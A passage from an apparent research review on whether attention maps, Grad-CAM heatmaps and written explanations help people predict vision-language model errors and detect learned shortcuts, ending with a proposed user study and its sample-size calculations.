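The kind of question may account for this. In *Look at Where You Think*, the evidence took up less than 1% of the image on average, so finding it was probably the hardest part, and a model that found it had a good chance of answering correctly. When the relevant object is large and central, most models will find it, so errors must come from later steps. Attention maps could therefore help indicate whether an answer is correct when the question depends on a small detail, but be useless when it asks about something like the colour of a banana.

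Even the difference between 22.1% and 11.0% is a weaker cue than it looks. With 166 questions, a p-value of 0.006 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.62 to 0.67, depending on how many the model got right. The five heads were also selected from the model's 576, of which only 17 put more than 5% of their image attention on the evidence. A map averaged over all heads would mostly reflect the other heads.

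*PSF-Med* (2026) reports a related difference for medical models that answer questions about chest X-rays. When rewording a question changed a model's answer, the model's attention to the region that radiologists had marked was 41% lower than when the answer stayed the same. Unstable answers are often wrong, but this measure would miss mistakes that a model repeats however the question is worded.

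Attention maps may also contain useful patterns that a viewer wouldn't think to look for. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, measured how abruptly attention changes from one patch to the next. In cases where a model's answer contradicted the image, the layer with the most attention on the image favoured the correct answer only 7.7% of the time, while the layer with the smoothest attention map favoured it 43% of the time.

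This comparison shows that the total amount of attention to the image is a poor reason for confidence. For example, LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes when asked whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body, and its attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced the answer. Because the comparison is between layers and uses only wrong answers, it doesn't show that smoothness separates right answers from wrong ones.

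### Heatmaps and confidence at a new hospital

The chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues compared heatmaps directly with model confidence on 303,768 decisions from each of two classifiers. As the section on expert feedback described, adding the maps to confidence hardly improved error detection, and the separate results for each help explain why.

The researchers divided the share of each map that fell on the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupied. A map with 80% of its weight on a chest that fills half the image scores 1.6. For one classifier, a convolutional network, the typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at all three sites, for both correct and false alarms. At the training hospital, this score had an AUROC of 0.484 for telling correct alarms from false ones, slightly worse than guessing. Confidence, measured as the distance from the classifier's decision threshold,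 had an AUROC of 0.646.

The map score did best in Vietnam, where it reached 0.618, compared with 0.685 for confidence. Of the alarms there, 56.6% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have reduced that share to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores would have reduced it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting alarms by map score would have left a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping them all.

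There is a mathematical reason to expect little from these maps. In this type of network, the values of the underlying map, including the negative ones that Grad-CAM removes, add up to the disease score, apart from a constant. The map therefore shows where the evidence behind the decision is, but provides no independent evidence of whether the decision is correct. A confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which is usually in the chest, as it is for a real finding.

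These models were classifiers that did not answer questions, and no radiologist looked at the maps. For VQA, the result mainly suggests comparing heatmaps with the model's reported confidence, which most studies of maps don't do. If a model can report a useful confidence value, a heatmap is worth showing as a warning of errors only if it improves on that value.

### A map is always there

Bias is hard to detect from the maps partly because attention weights must sum to one. Rescaling the image's share to fill a heatmap produces a picture even if that share was tiny.

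Consider two models looking at a green banana. Each divides its attention between the four regions of the image and the words of the question:

| | Banana | Bowl | Table top | Window | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.992 |
| Map of either model, rescaled | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | not shown |

Model A gives 80% of its attention to the image and Model B gives 0.8%, but their rescaled maps are identical. Now suppose the score for "yellow" over "green" is a weighted sum, in which the banana region counts −3 because the banana is green, the words count +2 because bananas are usually yellow, and the other regions count nothing:

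Model A: 0.40 × (−3) + 0.20 × 2 = −0.80, so it answers "green"

Model B: 0.004 × (−3) + 0.992 × 2 = 1.97, so it answers "yellow"

Model B would have answered "yellow" whatever the colour of the banana. Its map puts half of the weight on the banana, so a viewer may well conclude that the model based its answer on the image. Mann and colleagues also rescaled the image weights to sum to one before computing entropy and cluster count, so neither measure could have distinguished these two models.

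Showing the image's share of attention next to the map would help in this example but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Real models have many layers, and by the later ones, the word vectors may already contain information from the image. A model could then give the image little attention at the end and still depend on it, so altering the image is still the most direct test of whether it does.

*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) describes a real model much like Model B. LLaVA-RAD answers questions about chest X-rays, and it gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases, yet it still has an attention map for every image. The researchers covered each of 256 patches in turn, recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed, and compared these changes with the attention map. The correlation was 0.137, the only positive one among the models they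 tested on these images, but it means very little because covering any patch had almost no effect.

The other models did use the image, but their attention was slightly higher where covering a patch affected the answer less. The correlations were −0.098 for the medical model MedGemma and −0.117 for a general Qwen model. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlations were slightly positive, at about 0.06. The brightest area would not in either case have been a good guide to what the answer depended on.

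Even a faithful map of a model that does use the image can fail to reveal a bias. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was asked how many legs a one-legged swan had and answered "2" with near certainty. When the researchers blocked the model's attention to the patches that identified the bird as a swan while it produced its answer, it shifted towards the correct "1", which showed that attention to those patches had triggered the biased answer.

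### Heatmaps and planted shortcuts

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps reveal a bias that researchers have planted. They trained image classifiers to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it did not help distinguish them. In the third, there were no watermarks.

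The models in the first group learned the shortcut. Their AUROC for telling cats from dogs was 0.92 when the watermark was correlated with dogs, and fell to 0.79 when it was equally common on both animals. The models trained with the useless watermark scored 0.89 in both cases.

The researchers applied five heatmap methods, including Integrated Gradients, and measured the average brightness of the watermarked area relative to the whole image. When a watermark was present, the area was about twice as bright as the average for all the models, and brighter still for those that had never seen a watermark in training. If heatmaps showed what a model had learned, the area should have been much brighter for the models that relied on the watermark.

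The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in brightness, depending on the method. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the model had learned to use the watermark explained at most 3%. That figure somewhat understates what a viewer could tell from the maps, because it includes pictures without a watermark, where the two groups' maps hardly differed. But even in pictures with a watermark, the two groups' brightness values overlapped almost completely for four of the five methods.

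An edge-detection filter with no access to the model also highlighted the watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that these heatmaps mainly highlight conspicuous features of the picture. A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it as a shortcut, as Adebayo and colleagues found for hospital tags.

The study didn't include attention maps or Grad-CAM, the method that helped people most with the wolves and huskies, and it didn't involve questions in words. An equivalent test for VQA would be to train one model on data in which the answer for green courts is nearly always "tennis" and another on balanced data, then compare their attention maps for the same photographs. If the maps look alike, no viewer could use them to tell which model is biased.

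Heatmaps can still lead researchers to a real shortcut. In *Seeing Why* (2026), maps for a small quantum image classifier showed that its evidence for leopards ran along the top edge of the picture. The cue was accidental, as the leopard photographs in the dataset happened to have a dark top row. The outermost two pixels on each side made up 23% of the area but typically contained 89% of the evidence for "leopard". These were exact maps of the evidence, which are not available for ordinary vision-language models. When the researchers blanked out the border to test their suspicion, accuracy on leopards fell to 10%, which is much better evidence of the shortcut than a bright edge on a map.

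## User studies of written explanations and quality scores

If attention maps contain little information about whether an answer is right, a different kind of explanation might work better. Most recent user studies test written explanations, mainly because current vision-language models readily produce them. Anyone can ask for one, even from the strongest models, whose attention maps outsiders can't extract.

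In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question, then gave them back the answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. The explanation is a second output and need not describe how the model produced the answer. A model that answers "yellow" because it has learned to associate bananas with yellow can easily add that the banana looks ripe. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, whose explanations are fluent but not necessarily faithful.

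### Words and maps compared directly

Naiseh, Zieni and colleagues (2026) had people identify dog breeds with an AI's help in *Do Language Models Help or Harm?* Participants saw either a Grad-CAM map alone or a map with a narrative by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The narrative made them more confident, especially when the AI was right, but no more accurate overall. It also made them more likely to accept wrong predictions. Grad-CAM requires access to a model's internals, so GPT-4o was presumably explaining another model's predictions. If so, its narrative could hardly have been a report of how that model worked.

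Every participant saw a map, so this experiment can't show whether the map itself helped. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, included a group that saw no map. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the help of an AI that classified ten of them correctly. The table shows how much the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

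| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Showing the map made almost no difference compared with showing the prediction alone. The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, although the extra loss of accuracy on wrong predictions was only just significant (p = 0.035). Overall accuracy was highest with the written explanation because the AI was usually right. At these rates, the written explanation would lead to higher accuracy than the map only if the AI were right more than about 60% of the time. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they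 were vague or generic.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with 85 doctors and medical students. For each chest X-ray, an AI suggested a finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged whether it was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. When it was wrong, participants were 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a Grad-CAM map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. Yet they liked the written explanations best and the maps least. They also thought the model with maps was 17% less accurate than the model with written explanations, although the same classifier made all the predictions.

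Across all cases, none of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy. But when a good explanation accompanied right advice or a poor one accompanied wrong advice, accuracy was 6.3 points higher with words and a map together than with no explanation. This fits the benefit that Park and colleagues found for combining a sentence with a map. However, Kayser and colleagues needed three radiologists to identify these cases, and a user can't know in advance whether an explanation will help.

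### Systems that couldn't see colour

Participants in *The Illusion of Competence* assessed VQA systems instead of using their advice. The researchers created a known defect in the systems by giving them greyscale copies of some images. Participants saw every image in colour and didn't know about the copies. If explanations reveal what a system can't do, people who read them should have noticed a problem with how it processed colour.

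One group of 80 people saw the image, the question and the system's answer. Another group of 80 also saw a written explanation. Each person assessed 32 items (5,120 judgements in total), saying whether the answer was correct and rating the system's abilities and overall competence from 1 to 5. The researchers used only questions that a system answered correctly in colour and wrongly in greyscale, so all the greyscale items had wrong answers. The table gives the ratings for these items, averaged over the four combinations of system and dataset.

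| Rating on greyscale items | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises colours | 1.74 | 2.20 |
| Recognises shapes | 2.18 | 2.77 |
| Recognises materials | 1.88 | 2.52 |
| Understands the scene | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Is competent overall | 1.71 | 2.05 |

Explanations raised every rating, including the one for colours, which the systems could not detect. The reported p-value for colours, 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, was calculated as if 16 ratings by one person were independent, but it is small enough to remain significant after any plausible correction.

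Some of the increase may have been justified, such as the higher rating for shapes, which the systems could still recognise. The gap between the rating for colours and the average rating for the other three abilities also widened slightly, from 0.26 to 0.37, so the explanations may have helped people a little to locate the defect. But they should not have raised ratings of the systems' ability to recognise colours.

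The paper concludes that explanations make a system seem more competent regardless of how well it performs. Its figures for the colour images don't quite support this, because the average competence rating was slightly lower with explanations (4.29) than without (4.48). The drop occurred mainly because ratings for Park and colleagues' system fell from 4.50 to 3.71. Explanations made working and defective systems look more alike, which is arguably worse for a user than making both look better.

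The explanations concealed the defect because the systems guessed the missing colours. When asked about the season in a greyscale picture, one system answered "fall" and explained that the trees were green and the grass was dry. Trees are usually green, so the explanation itself reflects dataset bias. Participants noticed that such explanations didn't fit the pictures and rated the fit at 1.5 to 2.0 out of 5, but they still gave the systems more credit than people who saw only the answers did.

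Explanations had little effect on judgements of correctness. Participants accepted 7.7% of the wrong answers without explanations and 6.7% with them. They could judge each answer by comparing it with the picture, without understanding the system. Workers given instant feedback in 2018 had learned how a system behaved, but these participants saw a mixture of systems and defects, which made such learning hard.

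### Two scores for an explanation

He and colleagues prevented this kind of checking by hiding the image. They had blind and low-vision users in mind but left testing with them to future work. Participants saw a question, the answer options, and the model's answer and explanation, then said whether the answer was correct or that they were unsure. Some also saw scores for the explanation's quality.

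Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation fits the image. GPT-4o turns the visual details in the explanation into yes/no questions, worded so that "yes" confirms the detail, then looks at the image and answers them:

visual fidelity = number of "yes" answers ÷ number of questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the model's answer over the alternatives. GPT-4o masks every answer option in the explanation and rewrites the question with each option as a statement. Another model then estimates the probability that each statement follows from the masked explanation:

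contrastiveness = probability for the model's answer ÷ sum of the probabilities for all options

In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photograph when the correct answer was "afternoon". Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building, without giving the time, and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. Visual fidelity was 0.50. The probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost zero for morning and dawn, so contrastiveness was 0.98 ÷ 1.72 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is a good reason to doubt the answer.

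In the main test, 30 participants in each condition judged ten questions each from a set of 100. LLaVA-1.5-7B had answered half of the set correctly. The table's accuracy column excludes "unsure" responses, while the next two columns count them as not believing the answer. The shares of right answers believed and the d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | d′ |
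|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 78.7% | 60.7% | 0.52 |
| Random score | 59.9% | 69.3% | 50.7% | 0.49 |
| Visual fidelity | 62.9% | 82.7% | 58.7% | 0.72 |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 84.7% | 56.7% | 0.85 |
| Product of the two | 70.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 1.01 |

The abstract reports that scores improved accuracy by 11.1% and reduced belief in wrong answers by 15.4%. These figures are percentage-point differences between the product and no score. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 19% and belief in wrong answers fell by 25%.

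The random score contained no information, yet it reduced belief in wrong answers by 10.0 points, about two thirds of the reported effect. It also made people doubt right answers, so their sensitivity (d′) didn't improve. With the product, people doubted wrong answers more without trusting right ones less, and d′ nearly doubled. The gain in accuracy is therefore better evidence for the scores than the drop in false belief. The margin of error for the accuracy gain is about eight points even if all judgements are independent, so the gain is probably real but could be much smaller than 11 points.

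Accuracy also depended on how the researchers presented visual fidelity. It was 68.6% when they listed some of the details that GPT-4o had and hadn't confirmed, and 62.9% when they showed only the number. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found something similar for text-only questions, where people relied less on wrong answers if the explanations contained inconsistencies.

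The scores are a separate signal, like the error maps that Ray and colleagues added to attention maps, and much of their value may come from GPT-4o being better than LLaVA at interpreting images. On the full set of 500 questions, GPT-4o was right 91.0% of the time and LLaVA 69.6%. A user with access to GPT-4o might do better to ask it the original question. LLaVA's own confidence also separated its right and wrong answers fairly well on these questions, though not on a harder test. No group of participants was shown LLaVA's confidence.

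In a follow-up experiment, participants saw the answer first, then the explanation, and finally one or both scores or their average. Reading the explanation made them much more willing to judge, but barely more accurate. Across the seven groups that judged questions from the same dataset, the share of "unsure" responses fell from about 71% to 24% after the explanation, and to 7% after the scores. Excluding "unsure" responses, accuracy was about 59% before the explanation, 61% after it, and 63% after the scores.

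Neither score can reveal bias exploitation. An explanation that mentions a ripe yellow banana could score highly on both when the banana is yellow, even if the model gives the same answer for green ones.

### What the designs allow us to compare

These studies differ from the map experiments in what participants could see and what they had to judge:

| Study | Image visible | Model's answer visible | Judgement | Comparison |
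|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Yes | No | Will the model be right? | No map |
| Park and colleagues | Yes | No, but the correct answer was | Was the model right? | No explanation |
| *The Illusion of Competence* | Yes | Yes | Abilities and correctness | Answer alone |
| He and colleagues | No | Yes | Is the answer right? | Explanation with no score or a random one |
| Naiseh and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Which breed is it? | Grad-CAM alone |
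| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Melanoma or mole? | Prediction and confidence |
| Kayser and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Is the finding present? | Advice alone |

People have to anticipate an error when the model's answer is hidden, but they can check the answer when it is shown, which is easy with an ordinary photograph and nearly impossible without one. The 70.2% that participants reached with the product score therefore can't be compared with the 57% that Ray and colleagues reported for standard attention maps. The control group in the study by He and colleagues also read the explanations, so the 11.1-point difference measures what the scores added to the explanations. These participants could not see the image, so an attention map laid over it would have been of little use to them.

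The three direct comparisons of words and maps are better evidence on which helps viewers more. In all three, written explanations made people more inclined to agree with the AI when it was wrong, and words alone never clearly made people better at telling when to trust it. However, these experiments used dog breeds and medical images, and participants could see the AI's prediction, so they don't show whether words would help more than maps when lay people have to predict a VQA model's errors. Park and colleagues came closest to testing this, but they had no group that saw only the map.

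None of the studies asked participants whether a model was exploiting a bias, not even the greyscale experiment, in which the systems supplied colours that were missing from the images.

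## A systematic review of user studies and the design it points to

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI included any human evaluation. By early 2024, Müller had found 68 user studies, in 52 publications, that measured how saliency maps affect human performance.

Müller included only studies that used maps computed by a real method for a real neural network that classified images or did a related task, such as VQA. The studies also had to measure how well people performed a task and compare the result with a baseline, which could be random guessing. Müller left out theses, studies that used simulated AIs, and studies that only asked people whether they liked or trusted the maps.

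The review set no minimum standard of quality. It included studies with small samples or missing statistics as long as a reader could work out what the participants had done. Only 52.9% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of human performance, and at least 61.8% tested lay people. The review doesn't list VisQA, although it lists two other interview studies.

### Judging the AI or judging the image

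In 37 of the 68 studies (54.4%), the task was about the AI, such as predicting its failures or answers, or judging its bias. In 27 studies (39.7%), the task was about the image, such as naming a bird or finding a disease, and four studies (5.9%) had both kinds of task. Maps rarely helped with tasks about the image, except when they taught people to tell similar categories apart. They helped more often with tasks about the AI, but not reliably.

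Five studies asked people to predict whether the AI would be correct. By Müller's count, maps helped in two, didn't help in two, and helped in one only when the AI was wrong. Both positive results are weak evidence for attention maps in VQA. One is from Park and colleagues, whose judges already knew the correct answer. The other is from a study of an image classifier, which Müller summarizes as finding that maps showed people which features the AI used but not how these affected its predictions. The remaining three studies, two with null results and one with a mixed result, are the VQA experiments of 2018, 2020 and 2021.

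Müller found a clearer pattern in when the maps helped. In tasks about the AI, the benefit mostly appeared when the AI was wrong, and in tasks about the image, when it was right. (The preprint's abstract says so outright. The abstract of the version published in 2025 says only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the outcomes.)

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) had participants predict how an AI would classify images. According to the paper's regression, when the AI was wrong, predictions matched its classification 33% of the time without explanations and 47% with them. When it was right, the figures were 86% and 83%. At these rates, explanations improve predictions overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 18% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they would make predictions slightly worse.

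An explanation can also help people spot wrong answers just by making them more suspicious of the AI. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had people judge whether an AI's predictions were correct, and separately scored how well they recognised correct and incorrect predictions. SHAP, which credits each part of the input with a share of the result, led people to question the AI more than any other method did. It scored best of all the methods on one measure and worst on the other, so a review that recorded only the better score would have listed it as a success.

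### Why a tally is not an effect size

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with no maps. Müller recorded benefits in 55.3% of these, null effects in 70.2% and negative effects in 29.8%. The percentages total 155% because a study with a benefit in one condition and a null result in another counts under both. Müller warns against reading much into these percentages.

*Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, explains a more general problem with counting results this way. Two studies can estimate exactly the same effect, but if only one is large enough for the effect to be significant, the tally is one success and one failure. A tally also gives a study of 20 people the same weight as a study of 2,000, and doesn't show whether the benefit was one percentage point or twenty.

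Adding studies doesn't necessarily make a count of significant results more reliable. Suppose maps raise accuracy from 62% to 67% in every study, and each study collects 350 independent judgements per group, the number that seven workers would have produced in the 2018 experiment. Each study then has about a 28% chance of a significant result. Out of ten such studies, about seven will find no significant effect, and the chance that most will find a benefit is about 3%. With fifty studies, that chance is practically zero.

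A meta-analysis avoids this by averaging the sizes of the effects and giving more weight to the more precise ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to extract 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. For each comparison, the agents needed the means, the standard deviations and the numbers of participants, from which they could compute

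g = (mean with AI − mean without AI) ÷ standard deviation, corrected for small samples

Many of the effect sizes came from the same experiment, so the researchers used a three-level model, which doesn't treat them as independent. Nobody could run this analysis on all of Müller's studies, because many probably don't report the necessary figures.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments in which people made classification decisions with an AI's help. Across comparisons involving 7,706 participants, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the AI's predictions alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), so the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people without them. The gain was 0.11 for explanations that show which features mattered, including heatmaps. Studies at low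 risk of bias from flawed methods showed a gain of 0.05, and those at high risk showed a gain of 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues report a more encouraging result. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002), but that analysis was exploratory and compared experiments that also differed in their tasks and participants. Haag's comparison between people with and without explanations is the better test. Neither meta-analysis measured how well people judge the AI itself, so there is still no pooled estimate of how much an attention map helps people predict a model's errors or recognise its biases.

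### Two readings of the same ratings

Among the tasks people tried with saliency maps, Müller found the most consistent evidence of benefits for detecting biases and other faults, and calls the maps "a valuable tool to support bias detection". Müller cites studies by Adebayo and colleagues from 2020 and 2022 as evidence that maps help, but the 2022 study concluded that such explanations may be ineffective for finding an unknown false cue.

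Müller disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues about what counts as success. In the 2022 study, people who had not been given a warning gave the biased model a median rating of 3 out of 5 with SmoothGrad maps and 4 without them, a statistically significant difference. Müller correctly concludes that the maps made people less likely to recommend a biased model, but Adebayo and colleagues are also right that 3 is the middle of the scale, so people still hadn't rejected the model.

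The 2020 ratings can be read in the same two ways, although that study had no group without maps. With two of the three kinds of map, participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study rated the biased model much lower than the normal one, but some still recommended it.

An invented example shows how large the gap between the two readings can be. Suppose 100 people rate a biased model without maps and another 100 rate it with maps:

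| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median | Reject it (1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 5 | 15 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 4 | 20% |
| With maps | 8 | 27 | 30 | 27 | 8 | 3 | 35% |

The share who reject the model rises by a significant 15 points (p ≈ 0.02). But 65 of the 100 people with maps don't reject it, and 35 would sell it. If 20% of people with maps also reject a good model, their d′ for telling the two models apart is only 0.46.

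Which reading matters more depends on who is using the map. A company that shows each of two models to a hundred testers and compares the average ratings might well notice a problem with one of them. A single user with one model has no averages to compare, and is more likely than not to accept a biased model. The stricter reading is the right one for deciding whether people can judge bias from a map.

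Müller's conclusion also has less evidence behind it than the word "consistent" implies. The full list classifies ten studies as bias or fault detection. Some of these are interviews or practical exercises with developers. In one of the ten, Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions, people did hardly better than chance. In another, maps helped people confirm that a model had used a false cue but were less helpful for showing that it hadn't. Eight of the 68 studies are about VQA, and none of them is among the ten.

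Much like Colin and colleagues, Müller attributes the mixed results to maps showing where the evidence was but not how the model interpreted it. For VQA, this explanation predicts that maps will help people notice a shortcut in the image, but that an image overlay won't help them notice one in the wording of the question.

### A study that would test it

The design below would test that prediction and is inferred from the weaknesses of existing studies. It is not an established protocol, and a pilot would probably change some details.

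Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one open vision-language model on yes/no questions. In the first copy's training data, 95% of the examples with a small sticker somewhere in the picture would have the answer "yes". In the second copy's data, 95% of the questions that open with "Do you see" would have the answer "yes", a slightly stronger version of a regularity in the original VQA dataset. The third copy's data would contain as many stickers and as many "Do you see" questions, but the answers for each would be split equally between "yes" and "no".

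The researchers would then check what each copy had learned, using the spurious score and thresholds from 2022. For questions the model answers with "no", they would add the sticker to the picture or reword the question to open with "Do you see", and count how often the answer switches to "yes". Each biased copy should rely on its own cue, and the balanced copy on neither.

The same procedure can label individual answers. If a biased copy says "yes" with the cue and "no" without it, the cue decided the answer, whether or not "yes" was correct. Each participant would judge 40 answers:

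| Answer on the test | "Yes" is right | "Yes" is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, because of the sticker or the wording | 10 | 10 |
| Unbiased, with a cue that the model ignores | 5 | 5 |
| Unbiased, with no cue | 5 | 5 |

Every answer is "yes", because a "no" would reveal that the answer was unbiased. Someone who thinks "biased" just means "wrong" will score 50%, the same as guessing. Someone who calls an answer biased whenever there is a cue will score 75%, and only a person who can also tell when the model ignored the cue will do better. The biased items must all contain their cue, since a map can't highlight a sticker that isn't in the picture, as with the misclassified sheep in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*.

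Participants would see the model's answer and say whether it came from the content of the picture and question or from a habit the model learned in training. The instructions could use yellow bananas as the example, without mentioning stickers or wording. Keeping this question separate from correctness matters. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* notes that a user who distrusts a model that is right for an irrelevant reason gets marked down, whereas that user would score a point here.

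One group of participants would see no map, a second would see the true map, and a third would see a map from another item. The true map would show the weights on the question's words as well as on the image, because the image weights alone can't show a shortcut in the wording. The researchers would choose the layer and heads in advance, using other items. They would also check whether a program can use the maps to tell biased answers from unbiased ones. If it can't do so with thousands of examples, there is little point in recruiting people.

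The borrowed map has the same colours as a real one and takes as long to study, so a difference between these two groups must come from what the true map shows. But if the sticker were always in the same corner, a map from another item would also highlight that corner and be informative. The sticker's position therefore has to vary, and the borrowed maps should come from items picked at random, whether biased or not, with questions of the same length. The uninformative maps from the experiment with wolves and huskies, which Fel also describes, would be a weaker control, because people could probably tell them apart from real ones.

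Half of each group would get feedback after every practice item, and the other half would practise on the same items without feedback. Feedback helped people far more than maps did in 2018, and people may need it to make sense of a map. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies to build on. All ten gave people working with AI feedback on performance during the main task, and some did so both with and without explanations. Practice and test should use different stickers and question openings, which means training two additional biased copies. Otherwise, the feedback would tell people what to look for, as the warning did in the 2022 study.

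### Separating sensitivity from suspicion

The analysis has to show whether maps help people tell biased answers from unbiased ones or just make them call more answers biased. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of warning labels on AI-generated images, separated these two effects by including true claims with AI-generated pictures. The unbiased answers serve the same purpose here.

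One regression can estimate both, with people and items as random effects:

z(probability of saying "biased") = a + b × biased + c × map + d × biased × map + person + item

Here "biased" is +½ for a biased answer and −½ for an unbiased one, and "map" is 1 for the true map and 0 for the comparison group. The coefficient b is the comparison group's d′, c is the change in how readily people say "biased" in general, and d is the change in d′. Only d is evidence that the map helps people judge bias.

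The last two terms allow for some people being more suspicious than others and some items looking more suspicious than others. The full model should also let sensitivity vary between people, and the map's effect vary between items. Treating people and items as random samples allows conclusions about people and questions outside the experiment. A′ is a simpler statistic that runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses it to evaluate explanations of recommendations. It would do for a first look at each person's results, but it doesn't account for differences between items.

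### How many people it would take

The number of participants needed depends on how accurately people judge bias without a map, which nobody has measured. A plausible guess is 62%, about halfway between random guessing and the 75% someone would score by calling every cue a bias. This is also close to what untrained workers scored on failure prediction. A rise to 67% with a map would be modest but worthwhile. For people who don't favor either answer, it corresponds to an increase in d′ from 0.61 to 0.88.

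The usual formula for comparing two proportions, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.62 × 0.38 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ (0.67 − 0.62)²

= 7.84 × 0.457 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,430 judgements per arm

The guess about the baseline isn't critical. A rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560.

These have to be independent judgements, which would mean 1,430 people judging one answer each. If each person judges m answers, the number of judgements has to be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, the correction used earlier for repeated trials. With ρ at 0.05, meaning that 5% of the variation comes from stable differences between people, the numbers are:

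| Answers per person | Multiplier | Judgements per arm | People per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,430 | 1,430 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 2,074 | 208 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 2,789 | 140 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 4,219 | 106 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 8,509 | 86 |

Lengthening the sessions soon does little to reduce the number of people needed. Going from 40 answers per person to 100 lowers it by only 20 per arm, and the study will always need more than 71 per arm, however many answers each person judges. The required sample size is also sensitive to ρ. With 40 answers each, the study would need 64 people per arm if ρ were 0.02 and 176 if it were 0.10, so a pilot should estimate ρ.

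The number of items also limits what a study can detect. Suppose the true map helps by five points on average, but its effect varies across items with a standard deviation of 15 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, the total standard error can't exceed about 1.8 points (5 ÷ 2.8). With only 40 items in the whole experiment, variation across items alone contributes 15 ÷ √40, or 2.4 points, however many people take part.

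With 200 items, of which each person judges 40, the contribution falls to 1.1 points. The number of people must then rise from 106 to about 163 per arm to keep the total within the limit. Three arms, each with trained and untrained participants, make six groups and about 980 people, which would be enough to test the map separately with and without training. Each group would have to be roughly twice as large to show that training changes the map's effect by five points.

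That experiment is big but realistic. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 workers for theirs, although many failed the screening. The experiment should also examine the two shortcuts separately, because an average gain of five points could mean ten points for the sticker and none for the wording. It would be large enough to do so, since detecting a gain from 62% to 72% takes only about 340 independent judgements per arm.

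Stickers are easier to recognise than most real biases, so a positive result would need a follow-up with biases that a model has learned on its own. *SpurLens* (2025) describes a way to find them. It ranks photographs by how clearly a suspected cue appears and compares a model's performance at the two ends of the ranking. In a check on 20 object-cue pairs, the resulting performance gaps correlated at 0.988 with gaps based on people's labels. This method identifies the cues a model depends on in general, but to label a single answer as biased, researchers would still have to edit the cue out of the picture.
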